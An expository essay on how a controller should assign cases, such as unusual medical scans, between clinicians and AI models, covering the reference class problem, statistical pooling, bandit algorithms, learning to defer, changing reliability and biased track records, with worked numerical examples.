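Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, retell a puzzle from the philosopher Renée Bolinger. Of 1,000 people at a rodeo, 10 paid. The crowd includes 10 scouts, 9 of whom paid, and 3 Canadians, 2 of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian scout. The chance that he did not pay is 99%, 10% or 33%, depending on whether he is grouped with the whole crowd, the scouts or the Canadians. In fact, these numbers imply that Alfred paid. Nine scouts and two Canadians would make eleven payers, but only ten people paid, so one payer must be both a scout and a Canadian. If eleven people had paid, the numbers would not settle whether Alfred was one of them. Still, it helps to check what overlapping groups imply together before choosing one of them.

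### The generality problem

Reliabilism is a theory of what makes a belief justified. In *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, Conee and Feldman (1998) attack the version in which a belief is justified if and only if it comes from a process that reliably leads to true beliefs. They imagine that Smith looks out of a window, sees a maple and believes that a maple is there.

A one-time sequence of events, from the light on the leaves to activity in the brain, produced Smith's belief. Reliability is a tendency, so only a repeatable *type* of process can be reliable. But the sequence belongs to endlessly many types, including forming a belief by sight, identifying a tree by its leaves, and identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction (the window pane is solid, though transparent). These types differ widely in reliability, so the theory can't be applied to Smith's belief until someone specifies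 which type counts. Conee and Feldman require a rule for this that is principled, gives defensible verdicts and does not covertly rely on some other standard, such as whether the evidence was adequate. They think the prospects of finding one are "worse than bleak".

Everyday categories are too broad to supply the rule. A quick glance can justify the belief that there is a tree in the yard, but not a belief about how many leaves it has. William Alston turned to psychology instead and proposed that the relevant type is the one corresponding to the mental function that forms the belief. Conee and Feldman answer that many functions are at work at once, and that choosing the most specific one has absurd results. Their character Jones believes that nine is the magic number for elms. He counts the notches on a leaf, divides by six, gets nine and concludes that the tree is an elm. If only elms have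 that many notches, this process is perfectly reliable, so on this view Jones is as justified as a botanist.

Mark Heller replies that the context in which someone calls a belief reliable determines the relevant type of process. But the context usually doesn't single out a type, and the speaker may be mistaken about the process. For example, an onlooker may dismiss Smith's identification of a bird because Smith barely glimpsed it, unaware that Smith recognized its song. Juan Comesaña ties the type to the evidence on which the person based the belief. Matheson (2015), in *Is there a well-founded solution to the generality problem?*, argues that this proposal also fails and leads to new wrong verdicts.

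The reply closest to a controller's needs is statistical. Kampa's *A New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem* explains James Beebe's version. It starts with processes that solve the same problem by the same method on the same kind of mind, and picks the broadest class that can't be divided into parts with different success rates. "Inferring from what one sees in good conditions" might be such a class. It
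includes "in good conditions" because removing that phrase would change the success rate, and omits "on a Wednesday" because adding it would not. Julien Dutant and Erik Olsson found a serious flaw in this rule. One can always divide a class into the beliefs that turned out true and those that turned out false. Neither part can be divided further, so the rule implies that every true belief comes from a perfectly reliable process and every false one from a perfectly unreliable process. Kampa accepts the objection and offers a revised rule.

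Bishop (2009), in *Why the generality problem is everybody's problem*, argues that the problem faces anyone who trusts a judgment because of a known track record, which would include a controller that defends no theory of justification. Bishop's example is Paula, who does a few thousand simple sums between noon and 4:55 and then spends five minutes forming absurdly optimistic beliefs about the future. Paula defends these beliefs as products of a process with an excellent record, the one that produced all of Paula's beliefs between noon and five. Conee (2013), in *The specificity of the generality problem*, disputes that the problem extends that far. Whoever is right about justification, the warning applies to the hospital, where a supplier who defends the model's reading of an unusual scan by quoting its 92% overall accuracy is arguing as Paula does.

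The controller has one advantage over Beebe, because Dutant and Olsson's division depends on whether the answer was true, which isn't known when the controller assigns a scan. If the controller groups cases only by features recorded before the decision, it can follow something like Beebe's rule and split a group whenever the parts have different success rates. But it observes only a sample from each part. With enough features, every scan is unique, and a party's record on a group of one is always 100% or 0%.

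### How many outcomes a grouping needs

Suppose two parties are right on 85% and 80% of some kind of scan. The number of outcomes needed from each party to detect the difference is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two reliabilities. The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, meaning a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size. For 85% and 80%, n is about 900.

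With twenty kinds of scan, that becomes 18,000 outcomes per party. If one kind makes up 1% of all scans, the hospital has to read 180,000 scans to collect 900 of that kind for each party. Even if the parties were equally good at every kind, twenty independent tests at the 5% significance level would have a 64% chance of showing at least one difference. Correcting for this with a stricter threshold takes about 1,700 outcomes per party for each kind.

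Detecting a large difference takes far fewer cases. About 25 outcomes per party are enough to distinguish 90% from 56%, so the hospital's 50 were plenty for unusual scans as a whole.

These standards are also sometimes stricter than a controller needs, because it has to give the scan to somebody. If two parties are right 85% and 80% of the time and the controller has 100 outcomes for each, choosing the one with the better record picks the more accurate party about 82% of the time, and a wrong choice causes five extra errors per hundred scans. The controller can also keep learning through exploration. Dividing situations into fine groups is more dangerous where a party's failures are severe but rare, because the few cases in a group may include none of those failures.

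### Borrowing from the rest of the record

*Partial pooling* is a compromise between one success rate for all cases and a separate rate for each group. It pulls the estimate for a small group towards the party's overall success rate, and pulls less as the group gains cases.

Suppose a party is right on 3 of 10 unusual scans but has been right about 80% of the time in general. The controller can express the general record as a *prior*, a distribution over the party's possible reliabilities before it sees the ten scans. The prior Beta(8,2) works like eight imaginary right answers and two wrong ones. Adding the real results gives Beta(8 + 3, 2 + 7), or Beta(11,9). Its average, 11/20, gives an estimate of 0.55, whereas the ten scans alone would give 0.30. If the party were right on 30 of 100 unusual scans, the estimate would be 38/110, or about 0.35.

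The size of the imaginary record reflects an assumption about how much the party's reliability varies from one kind of case to another. Beta(8,2) implies a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. Beta(80,20) has the same average but a standard deviation of 4 points, so ten scans would move the estimate only to 0.75. The controller can estimate this spread from the kinds of case where it has many outcomes.

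Pooling misleads when a party does much worse in one kind of case. A model that never met an implant in training may be right on only 30% of implant scans, however well it reads the others. Its general record comes mostly from routine scans, so it isn't evidence of how well the model reads implant scans. If the other party is right half the time, the estimate of 0.55 for the model sends these scans to the model, which is the worse reader. If the model stays right 30% of the time, its estimate drops to 0.50 after a total of 15 implant scans under Beta(8,2), but only after 150 under Beta(80,20).

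A poor record can suggest that the prior is wrong, though. If Beta(8,2) were correct, a party would get three or fewer right out of ten only about 1.5% of the time. A controller can allow for this in its prior. Suppose it starts with a 10% chance that the new kind of case is unlike the rest, so that any reliability from 0 to 1 is equally likely there. After 3 right out of 10, that chance rises to 49% and the estimate of the party's reliability falls to 0.44, low enough to send the scans to the other party.

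Partial pooling usually reduces the average error over many groups, but it often increases the error for exceptional ones. It also leaves part of the reference class problem unsolved, since someone has to decide which other cases should inform the estimate for a small group.

### Grouping cases that algorithms cannot tell apart

In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) group cases for a narrower purpose, to find where human judgment adds something to an algorithm. They put cases together when no algorithm in a chosen class can usefully tell them apart, then test whether the human can do so within each group.

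Let Y be the outcome (1 for ill, 0 for healthy) and f(X) an algorithm's prediction from the recorded features X. A group S is *α-indistinguishable* if, for every algorithm f in the class,

|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α

Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. When α is small, no algorithm in the class predicts much about who within the group is ill. In each group, Alur and colleagues fit a straight line that predicts the outcome from the human's judgment Ŷ, and they prove that

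error of the line + 4 × Cov(Y, Ŷ)² ≤ error of any algorithm in the class + 2α

where the errors are mean squared errors and the covariance is the one within the group. Suppose half the patients in a group are ill, and a clinician is right about 70% of the ill and 70% of the healthy. If the algorithms cannot separate these patients at all, the best they can do is predict 0.5 for everyone, with an error of 0.25. The covariance between the clinician's judgment and the outcome is 0.10, so using it reduces the error by 0.04, to 0.21.

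They tried this on 500 chest X-rays, with eight algorithms from a public competition and three radiologists. The majority vote of five other radiologists served as the truth. For collapsed lung, the radiologists and the algorithms performed about equally well overall. To form groups, the researchers described each X-ray by the eight algorithms' yes-or-no answers and had a clustering program divide the X-rays into two groups. In one of them, with 148 X-rays (29.6%), all eight algorithms answered yes every time. The published percentages imply these counts for that group:

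| Reader | Ill patients detected (of 106) | Healthy patients cleared (of 42) | Right answers (of 148) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each algorithm | 106 | 0 | 106 |
| Radiologist 1 | 89 | 18 | 107 |
| Radiologist 2 | 77 | 20 | 97 |
| Radiologist 3 | 99 | 8 | 107 |

Alur and colleagues conclude that the radiologists outperform every algorithm. They measure performance by the correlation between answers and truth, which they set at zero for a reader who always says yes. Their conclusion is right by that measure, and the radiologists clearly have information that the algorithms' answers lack. If we count right answers instead, two radiologists gain one case each and the third loses nine. When Radiologist 1 says no, the chance of illness drops from 72% to 49%, which is only just low enough to change the best action if both kinds of error are equally bad. If missing a collapsed lung is worse than a false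 alarm, the hospital should still treat the patient as ill.

Judging the three radiologists by a vote of other radiologists may also make them look more accurate than they are, since they could share their colleagues' mistakes. On the other hand, they saw only the X-ray, and they might do better in a hospital, where they might also examine the patient. Two of the four other conditions gave similar results, and the other two had too few cases to tell.

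A second test used a much larger class of algorithms. People looked at photographs of teams that had attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each team had escaped. A predictor built from 33 features of the photographs was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best group of people. The researchers grouped the photographs so that no shallow decision tree could improve much on that predictor within a group. The people's guesses still helped to predict the outcome in every non-empty group.

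*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine et al., 2024) applied the method to the emergency patients with gut bleeding from the earlier admissions study. Grouping 2,893 patients with identical records on nine features produced 669 groups, most with only a handful of patients. Grouping together patients whom shallow decision trees could not separate produced seven groups. On 724 other patients, physicians' decisions still carried information within these groups, but adding the decisions to the predictions lowered the mean squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, not a significant improvement.

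For each of the seven groups, a hospital can admit everyone, discharge everyone or ask the physician, which makes 2,187 possible policies. One policy consults the physician in only one group and automates 86% of decisions. It would admit 97.4% of the patients who had a bad outcome and 53.6% of the rest, whereas physicians alone admitted 99.7% and 77.0%. Alur and colleagues caution that guidelines call for admitting at least 99% of patients who would have a bad outcome. They also selected the attractive policies and scored them on the same 724 patients, so the best ones would probably do worse on new patients.

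### How far prediction can settle the grouping

A controller can compare groupings by how well they predict, on new cases, whether each party will be right. If the hospital's rates hold, predicting for every scan that the model has a 92% chance of being right gives a mean squared error of 0.074. Predicting separately for routine and unusual scans reduces this to 0.059. The same split leaves the error for the clinician at 0.075, because the clinician does about equally well on both kinds of scan. A grouping that improves predictions for one party may therefore barely improve them for another.

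Roth and Tolbert show that checking predictions can also settle many disputes between groupings. Suppose two statistical models forecast the clinician's reliability on each scan, one mainly from implants and the other mainly from the type of scanner. Both match the record on every group checked so far, yet they often differ by more than 10 points. On the scans where the first forecast is higher by more than 10 points, the average forecasts also differ by more than 10 points, so at least one of them misses the clinician's actual rate by more than 5. If the forecasts average 90% and 75% and the clinician was right on 77%, the first model is wrong on those scans. Correcting it lowers its squared error, which cannot fall below zero, so after a limited number of corrections the two models agree on nearly all scans.

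Roth and Tolbert estimate that models that start out fairly accurate need roughly 34,000 outcomes, leaving out constant factors, to agree within 5 points on 95% of cases. An insurer may have that many, but the hospital has 1,000. Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since two models that forecast 92% for every scan agree perfectly and both miss the implants. Roth and Tolbert accept that the problem remains for any single case.

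People still have to make several choices when they use prediction to group situations. Alur and colleagues note that more than one grouping can meet their definition, and they offer no rule for choosing between them. People must also choose the class of algorithms, and a group that shallow trees cannot split may be easy for a larger model to split. A split can also improve forecasts without changing any assignment, as when the model is the better choice in both parts.

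We can compare groupings of situations by how well they predict, but only groupings that we can build from the recorded features. Roth and Tolbert recall an evening at the Cosmos Club in Washington, where a white woman handed the historian John Hope Franklin, a black member, her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Most of the attendants were black and few of the members were, so race helped to predict who worked there. But every attendant wore a uniform, and Franklin did not. If the records had included race but not clothing, grouping people by race would have seemed to work well.

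## Learning from outcomes while assigning the work

A controller that assigns its first 1,000 scans by coin toss learns a great deal, but more patients are misdiagnosed while it learns. With the hospital's original reliabilities, coin tosses would give an expected 919 correct diagnoses, 35 fewer than the 954 expected from sending routine scans to the model and unusual ones to the clinician.

Most controllers have to learn while they work, so every assignment affects both a patient and the track record. Statisticians call this a *bandit* problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler facing several machines with unknown payouts learns about a machine only by playing it. In a *contextual bandit*, the gambler also gets some information before each play, as the controller does when it detects that a scan is unusual. In the simplest case, one party decides alone and the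 outcome arrives before the next scan.

The usual yardstick is *regret*, the expected reward lost by not having known the best party from the start:

regret after T cases = sum over the T cases of (expected reward from the best party for that case − expected reward from the party chosen)

Each routine scan that goes to the clinician adds 0.04 to the coin-tosser's regret, and each unusual scan that goes to the model adds 0.34. With 450 such routine scans and 50 such unusual ones, the total is 35. If the controller keeps tossing coins, its regret grows in proportion to T. The regret of a controller that learns well grows more slowly than T, so its average regret per case shrinks towards zero. A controller can't calculate its own regret because it doesn't know the true reliabilities, but people use regret to compare methods in theory and in simulations.

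### How a greedy controller gets stuck

A *greedy* controller always picks the party with the best record so far. Suppose that in another hospital the clinician is right on 80% of unusual scans and the model on 60%. The controller tries each once. There is a 12% chance that the clinician gets the first scan wrong and the model gets the next one right, which leaves the clinician with a success rate of 0% and the model with 100%. The model's rate can never fall to 0% after that, so the clinician never gets another unusual scan, and the hospital makes on average 20 extra errors per hundred unusual scans from then on.

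A cautious prior helps only a little. If the controller starts from Beta(1,1), which treats every reliability as equally likely, then after those two scans it estimates the clinician's reliability at one third and the model's at two thirds. It assigns the clinician another scan only if its estimate for the model drops below one third. If the model is right 60% of the time, the chance that this ever happens is about 4%.

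When bad luck makes a party look worse than it is, the error lasts because the controller stops using that party and sees no more of its outcomes. The controller corrects the opposite error because it keeps using the party and soon sees more failures.

Bhatt, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?*, propose a greedy rule for choosing among several humans and AI systems. They divide cases into fixed regions, such as school subjects, and estimate each party's success rate in each region from its right and wrong answers plus a few imaginary ones. The controller then picks the party with the highest score:

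score = success rate in this region × average success rate over all regions ÷ cost

The rule has no exploration, so a party with an unlucky start can drop out for good. The rule can also pick the party that is worse at the present case, even though the choice has no effect on who gets later cases. For example, if one party is right 75% of the time in this region and 80% overall, and another is right 70% here and 90% overall, their scores at equal cost are 0.60 and 0.63, so the rule picks the second. Dividing by cost is also risky because it ignores the stakes. A party that is right half the time at a cost of 1 scores higher than one that is right 95% of the time at a cost of 4, even if a mistake costs a thousand. Subtracting the cost from the expected reward avoids this.

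To judge whether choosing between parties is worthwhile, Bhatt and colleagues divide the success rate from always using the best party in each region by the success rate from picking at random. For the original hospital, this ratio is 0.954/0.919, or 1.04. For two parties who are right 90% and 50% of the time on everything, it is 1.29, even though every case should go to the first party. Dividing by the best single party's success rate instead seems more useful. It gives 1.04 for the hospital and 1.00 for the other pair.

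Bhatt and colleagues also tried the rule on 80 people answering mathematics questions at three levels. Participants could answer for themselves, or spend points to hand a question to a language model or to a simulated person of average ability. They got 58% right when left to choose, about 61% with the rule's suggestions, and 65.2% when a mistake of their own forced them to hand over their next question at that level. A pilot group working without help had averaged about 60%. Giving every question to whichever of the average person and the language model was better at that level would have produced about 62%, which doesn't fully explain the 65.2%. Differences between individuals may account for some of the gap. Bhatt and colleagues suspect that the forced handovers made people more alert, which would be useful but wouldn't be an improvement in assignment.

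### Thompson sampling

In 1933, William Thompson proposed a way to avoid the greedy trap, with medical treatments in mind. His method, *Thompson sampling*, makes the choice more random when the controller is more uncertain.

1. For each party and each kind of case, the controller keeps a Beta distribution over that party's possible reliabilities, starting from Beta(1,1).
2. When a case arrives, the controller draws one random number from each party's distribution for that kind of case.
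3. It gives the case to the party with the highest draw.
4. When the outcome arrives, it updates the chosen party's distribution, adding 1 to the first number for a right answer or to the second for a wrong one.

Each party's chance of getting the case equals the probability, given the evidence so far, that it is the best choice. After the unlucky start, the clinician's distribution is Beta(1,2) and the model's is Beta(2,1). A random draw from the clinician's distribution is higher than one from the model's a sixth of the time, so the clinician still has a one-in-six chance of getting the next unusual scan.

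Suppose the model then reads so many unusual scans that the controller is practically certain of its 60% accuracy on them. The table gives the clinician's chance of being assigned the next one.

| Clinician's record on unusual scans | Distribution | Chance of getting the next one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 right of 1 | Beta(1,2) | 16% |
| 1 right of 2 | Beta(2,2) | 35% |
| 2 right of 3 | Beta(3,2) | 52% |
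| 8 right of 10 | Beta(9,3) | 88% |

With a 16% chance of choosing the clinician on each scan, the controller has only a 3% chance of going twenty scans without doing so. Once chosen, the clinician needs only two right answers to become the more likely choice. Exploration decreases as evidence accumulates, without a preset schedule. If the two reliabilities are fixed and different, expected regret eventually grows only logarithmically with the number of cases, so it rises about as much between the 1,000th and 10,000th cases as between the 10,000th and 100,000th.

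The controller can easily account for costs. If a right diagnosis is worth 100 units and the clinician's time costs 2, it multiplies each draw by 100, subtracts the cost, and compares the results. It can also use the priors from the last section, so a party with a long general record need not start from Beta(1,1) on a new kind of scan. But with many features, keeping a separate distribution for every kind of case becomes unworkable, and the controller has to learn a rule that maps features to parties.

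### Learning to defer

Learning to defer produces such a rule, and usually trains the model along with it. Training can then focus on the cases the model will keep, rather than those a clinician would handle better.

Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, give the standard loss function, which training tries to make as small as possible:

- if the model answers, the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one;
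- if the model defers to expert j, the loss is cⱼ, which covers both the expert's mistakes and the price of asking.

In a common version, cⱼ = (m + β)/(1 + β), where m is 1 if the expert is wrong and 0 if right, and β is the consultation fee. Dividing by 1 + β keeps the loss between 0 and 1. If the fee for asking the original hospital's clinician is 0.1, the expected loss on unusual scans is 0.44 for the model and (0.10 + 0.10)/1.1, or 0.18, for the clinician. On routine scans, it is 0.04 for the model and 0.16 for the clinician. The best rule therefore defers only the unusual scans to the clinician.

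This loss is hard to minimize directly. It jumps when the system switches from one choice to another and is flat everywhere else, so a small change to the model's parameters usually makes no difference. In 2020 Mozannar and Sontag treated "defer" as one more answer the system could give, alongside the possible diagnoses. They replaced the jumpy loss with a smooth substitute, which with several experts takes the form

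Φ(true diagnosis) + Σⱼ (1 − cⱼ) × Φ("defer to expert j")

where Φ(k) is an ordinary training penalty that is small when the system scores option k highly. An expert who was right gets a weight of 0.91 with the fee above, and one who was wrong gets a weight of zero. Each training case thus raises the score of the true diagnosis and of deferring to every expert who found it. Mozannar and Sontag's substitute was the first with a proof that, given enough data and a flexible enough model, minimizing it leads to the best rule for the original loss.

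The sum runs over all the experts, so the standard method needs data on whether each of them was right on every training case. With three clinicians and 1,000 scans, that means collecting 3,000 readings before the system has assigned anything, while a working hospital's records contain only one reading per scan.

*Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of readings. For each training case, the algorithm picks one expert at random, then uses a second random draw to decide whether to ask that expert. The chance of asking is high when the deferral rules that still fit the evidence disagree about that expert on that case. An answer that the algorithm had a one in four chance of requesting counts four times, to make up for similar answers it never requested. In the paper's experiments, this matched the accuracy of the standard method with fewer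 than 40% of the expert answers. However, the algorithm starts from cases whose true answers are already known, so it suits an archive of scans with biopsy results better than a stream of new patients.

### Feedback from the chosen party only

Dang and colleagues bring learning to defer closer to a contextual bandit. Their system handles cases one at a time and receives feedback only on whether the option it chose was right. If it makes a wrong diagnosis itself, the feedback does not include the correct one. The available experts can also change between cases, as clinicians come on and off shift, and the system compares the scores of those who are present.

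On case number t, the system picks an available option at random with probability t^(−1/3), capped at one half. Otherwise, it takes the available option with the highest score. The probability of a random pick falls to 10% by the 1,000th case and 1% by the millionth, which adds up to about 150 random picks over 1,000 cases and about 15,000 over a million. As in the budgeted method, results from unlikely picks get extra weight. At the 1,000th case with five options, a low-scoring option has a 2% chance of selection, so its result counts fifty times. This weighting keeps the estimates right on average but makes them noisy, and exploring less would make them noisier.

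Dang and colleagues prove that expected regret, measured against the best single deferral rule in hindsight, grows no faster than T^(2/3), where T is the number of cases. At that rate, halving the average regret takes eight times as many cases. The proof assumes that one linear rule is ideal for every case under the smooth substitute loss. The bound also has large constants. With two diagnoses and two clinicians, even under generous assumptions about the unstated constants, it stays above one error per case until T reaches about 36,000, so it guarantees nothing for a hospital with 1,000 scans. The method may still work well on 1,000 scans, but only a trial could show that.

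The regret improves to order √T if every case has one option that is far better than the rest. Halving the average regret then takes only four times as many cases. Dang and colleagues score each diagnosis by its probability and each expert by 1 minus the expected cost, and they require the best option to have at least 1 − 1/√T of the total score on every case. That is 99% when T is 10,000. The condition fails when a scan is so clear that both the model and the clinician are almost sure to read it correctly, because each then has about half of the total. In a hospital, most scans would be like this. Dang and colleagues call the condition a theoretical regime and don't claim that their own test data satisfy it.

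Their main test used 100,000 news articles in four categories. Each of three simulated experts knew two categories and guessed on the other two, and the pair each expert knew gradually changed. The system kept finding experts who were right on the articles it sent them, and its overall accuracy rose during the shift. It used a different update from the one in the proof and explored about twice as much, making roughly 6,000 random picks in all.

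### Consulting a party without adopting its answer

In all these methods, whoever gets the case decides it. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, October 2026) drops that assumption. Its system asks an expert for an answer, corrects it, and uses the corrected version.

Suppose a radiologist overestimates the size of tumors by 3 mm on average, with a random error of 1 mm. The mean squared error is 3² + 1², or 10. If the model has a mean squared error of 4, a controller that has to accept answers unchanged should never ask the radiologist. But subtracting 3 mm from each of the radiologist's estimates reduces their mean squared error to 1, well below the model's. An inaccurate party can therefore be the right one to consult if its errors are predictable.

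The greedy trap takes another form here. Early on, the system may have learned to subtract only 1 mm, which leaves a squared error of 2² + 1² = 5, still worse than the model's 4. If the controller then stops asking, it gets no more readings to improve the correction. Montreuil and colleagues handle this by separating the error the system observes from the error it could reach with a finished correction. They prove a limit on the total loss from unfinished corrections and allow for it when deciding whether to ask for an answer. They also use *optimism*, an alternative to Thompson sampling that adds a bonus to a party's score when the estimate is uncertain. Under their assumptions, which include linear models of how error depends on the features, regret grows no faster than about √T × log T.

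The method had a lower total cost than seven alternatives on four streams of data, one synthetic and three based on weather records. Its margin over the best alternative was 7% on one stream and 2 to 3% on the others. Most of the advantage seems to come from correcting the experts' answers, since the alternatives all used them unchanged. A simpler optimistic controller given the same ability to correct did equally well on three of the four streams. A version of Thompson sampling for linear models, without corrections, had a higher total cost than two plain optimistic rules on every stream. All the experts were machine-learning models or simulated sensors, and nobody has yet shown that a clinician's errors are stable enough to correct in this way. The setting is also easier than the hospital's because the true value arrives after every case, so the system can check its own prediction even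 when an expert answered.

### When reliability changes

Clinicians get tired or gain experience, suppliers update their models, and a new scanner can change how well both clinicians and models read images. The simplest way to account for these changes is *discounting*, where the controller multiplies the weight of every past outcome by a number slightly below 1 each time a new outcome arrives.

Suppose a model has long been right on 60% of unusual scans and an update raises this to 90%. After 200 outcomes from before the update and 50 from after it, the plain success rate would be about 66%, and the rate with a discount of 0.98 would be about 79%. But the discount also keeps the estimate noisy, because no record is ever more informative than about 100 equally weighted outcomes, however long the controller runs. If two parties are right 85% and 80% of the time, the controller will keep ranking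 them in the wrong order about 18% of the time.

The timing of the discount also matters. If the controller discounts a party's record only when that party decides a case, a neglected party keeps its bad record forever. If it discounts every record as time passes, the neglected party's distribution drifts back towards the prior, and Thompson sampling starts to try that party again. Exploration then continues indefinitely, as it should, because an unused party may have improved. A schedule like t^(−1/3) suits this poorly because by the millionth case the system would try each low-scoring option very rarely.

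Forgetting older outcomes doesn't always help. Montreuil and colleagues tested a method that gives older outcomes less weight, and it did worse than two similar methods with full memory on three of the four streams and only narrowly better on the fourth. Two methods that restart the record when they detect a sudden change did worse than both full-memory methods on every stream.

Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, published in June, compares simple and elaborate ways of adjusting an AI's authority. The setting is investment, and the executed decision is a blend:

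decision = a × AI's recommendation + (1 − a) × recommendation of an established process

The simple policy, shrinkage, pulls the decision towards the established process. The adaptive policy chooses the weight a to maximize long-run value, with a penalty for giving the AI authority when beliefs about the market are uncertain, are changing quickly or suggest heavy losses. Dixon tested four other policies, including fixed rules modeled on American bank supervisors' guidance, in 100 simulations for each kind of AI.

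| Simulated AI | Best policy and score | Runner-up and score |
|---|---|---|
| Persistently poor | Shrinkage, −0.0016 | Adaptive, −0.0022 |
| Fragile | Adaptive, 0.0482 | Fixed rules, 0.0389 |
| Improving | Adaptive, 0.0557 | Fixed rules, 0.0077 |
| High quality | Adaptive, 0.0472 | Fixed rules, −0.0042 |

The result is plausible, since a simple rule is enough to keep a bad AI out and adaptation helps when quality may change. But the adaptive policy was scored on the same objective it maximizes, which makes its success less impressive. On a standard measure of investment return relative to risk, its average rank only tied with that of a simple confidence threshold. It was also slow to give a good AI more authority. In a separate set of 500 simulations with an improving AI, following the AI alone earned 7.5% a year, the adaptive policy 5.0% and the established process 4.1%. The same caution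 helped with a fragile AI, where following the AI alone lost 2.5% a year and the adaptive policy gained 5.6%.

AI capability is now changing so fast that any record of it soon goes out of date. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November report from the evaluation organization METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that the abilities AI models need for AI research and development are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) found that the length of task AI models complete half the time, measured in human working time, had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or grown a little over threefold a year. That figure does not carry over directly to medical scans. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity,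 and that AI ability is uneven across fields.

A hospital's record of how its installed model performs remains valid as long as the model, the scanners and the patients stay the same, even when newer models are better. General conclusions about what AI can do become outdated as models improve, and the record of each version becomes outdated when the hospital replaces it. Suppose the hospital reads 100 unusual scans a month, divides them equally between the parties, and gets a new model every four months. Each version then produces about 200 outcomes, enough to detect a gap of 11 percentage points but far short of the 900 needed to detect a gap of 5.

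The controller can supplement the new version's short record with part of the old version's. If the old version was right on 56 of 100 unusual scans, the controller might count that as 5.6 right out of 10. If the new version then gets 9 of its first 10 right, the estimate is 73%, compared with 59% if the old record kept its full weight. How much to carry over depends on how similar the versions are judged to be, and the supplier's description of the update may be the only evidence at first.

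### Exploring where errors are grave

Exploration assigns some patients to the party that looks worse, and many people find this unacceptable when a mistake could kill someone. This objection rules out some methods. No hospital could allow the forced exploration of Dang and colleagues, for example, which picks at random among all the options, including the diagnoses themselves. With two possible diagnoses and one clinician, two out of three random picks would give the patient a diagnosis without regard to the scan.

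Choosing at random between two competent readers is easier to defend. If the evidence doesn't show which is better, a patient loses nothing in expectation by going to either, and doctors justify randomized trials on similar grounds. Refusing to explore also harms patients. The greedy hospital makes 20 extra errors per hundred unusual scans indefinitely, although nobody can tell which patients would have done better with the clinician.

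A hospital can also limit in advance the expected number of extra errors from trying a new model. Suppose the clinician is right on 90% of unusual scans, and over the next 1,000 of them the hospital will accept at most 1% fewer right diagnoses, or 9 extra errors. If the model could be right as little as 50% of the time, each scan assigned to it adds at most 0.4 expected errors, so the hospital can assign it 22 scans. That is nearly enough to distinguish the clinician from a model that is right 56% of the time, but too few to detect a gap of a few percentage points.

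I think the best argument for the objection is that a little exploration exposes patients to rare disasters while teaching the hospital almost nothing about how likely they are. If a model makes a fatal mistake once in 1,000 scans, 22 trials have about a 2% chance of including one. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, the hospital would need about 3,000 scans without a fatal mistake.

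Bhatt and colleagues let their controller use a list of which parties may take which cases. Their example, based on the European Union's AI Act, reserves every high-risk case for humans. Under such a ban, the record will never include the AI's results on those cases, so live assignments cannot provide a reason to lift the ban, however much later models improve.

The hospital needs other evidence for that. It can test the model on archived scans with known diagnoses, or have it read new scans without anyone acting on its answers. This is much harder when a human and an automated system share the driving of a car, because nobody can observe how a trip would have gone with the other driver in control, except in a simulator. If live trials are the only option, a controller can start with cases in which someone would catch a mistake in time, such as scans that a second reader will check anyway.

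## How past assignments distort the record

Few hospitals choose at random who reads a scan. Staff send hard cases to whoever they trust most, follow up only some patients, and act on impressions that nobody writes down. These practices may be sensible, but the track record they produce can make a good party look bad, and a controller that learns from it may then assign cases badly.

### Unequal cases

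Suppose a hospital has assigned 2,000 scans as follows.

| | Clinician | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Routine scans | 95 right of 100 (95%) | 810 right of 900 (90%) |
| Unusual scans | 630 right of 900 (70%) | 60 right of 100 (60%) |
| All scans | 725 right of 1,000 (72.5%) | 870 right of 1,000 (87%) |

The clinician is better at both kinds of scan but looks much worse overall. Statisticians call this *Simpson's reversal*. It happens here because 90% of the clinician's scans were unusual, and both the clinician and the model are less accurate on those. The assignment made sense, because a clinician with time for only half the scans should read mostly unusual ones, where the clinician's lead is 10 points instead of 5. A controller that compared only the totals would send those scans to the model and get 60% of them right instead of 70%.

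One remedy is to *stratify*, which means calculating each party's success rate separately for each kind of scan, then averaging the rates using the same mix of scans for both parties. Half of these 2,000 scans were routine, so the clinician's adjusted rate is (95 + 70)/2, or 82.5%, and the model's is (90 + 60)/2, or 75%.

*Inverse-probability weighting* gets the same answer by counting each outcome more heavily the less likely that party was to get that kind of case:

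weight = 1 / P(this party gets the case, given its recorded features)

The clinician got 100 of the 1,000 routine scans, so each of those outcomes counts 10 times, and 900 of the 1,000 unusual scans, so each of those counts 1.11 times. The clinician's weighted number of right answers is 95 × 10 + 630 × 1.11, or 1,650 out of 2,000 (82.5%). The same calculation for the model gives 1,500 (75%). Weighting is more practical when the record has many features, because the controller needs only a formula for how assignments depend on them, not a large group of cases for every combination. A controller that uses Thompson sampling can store the exact probability each time it assigns a case.

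Both methods need *overlap*, meaning each party has some chance of getting each kind of case. If the clinician had never read a routine scan, there would be no clinician outcomes on routine scans to weight. With little overlap, the estimate depends mostly on a few outcomes. The model's 75% depends heavily on 100 unusual scans, so the clinician's adjusted lead of 7.5 points has a standard error of 2.8 points. An even split of the same 2,000 scans would have reduced that error to 1.7 points.

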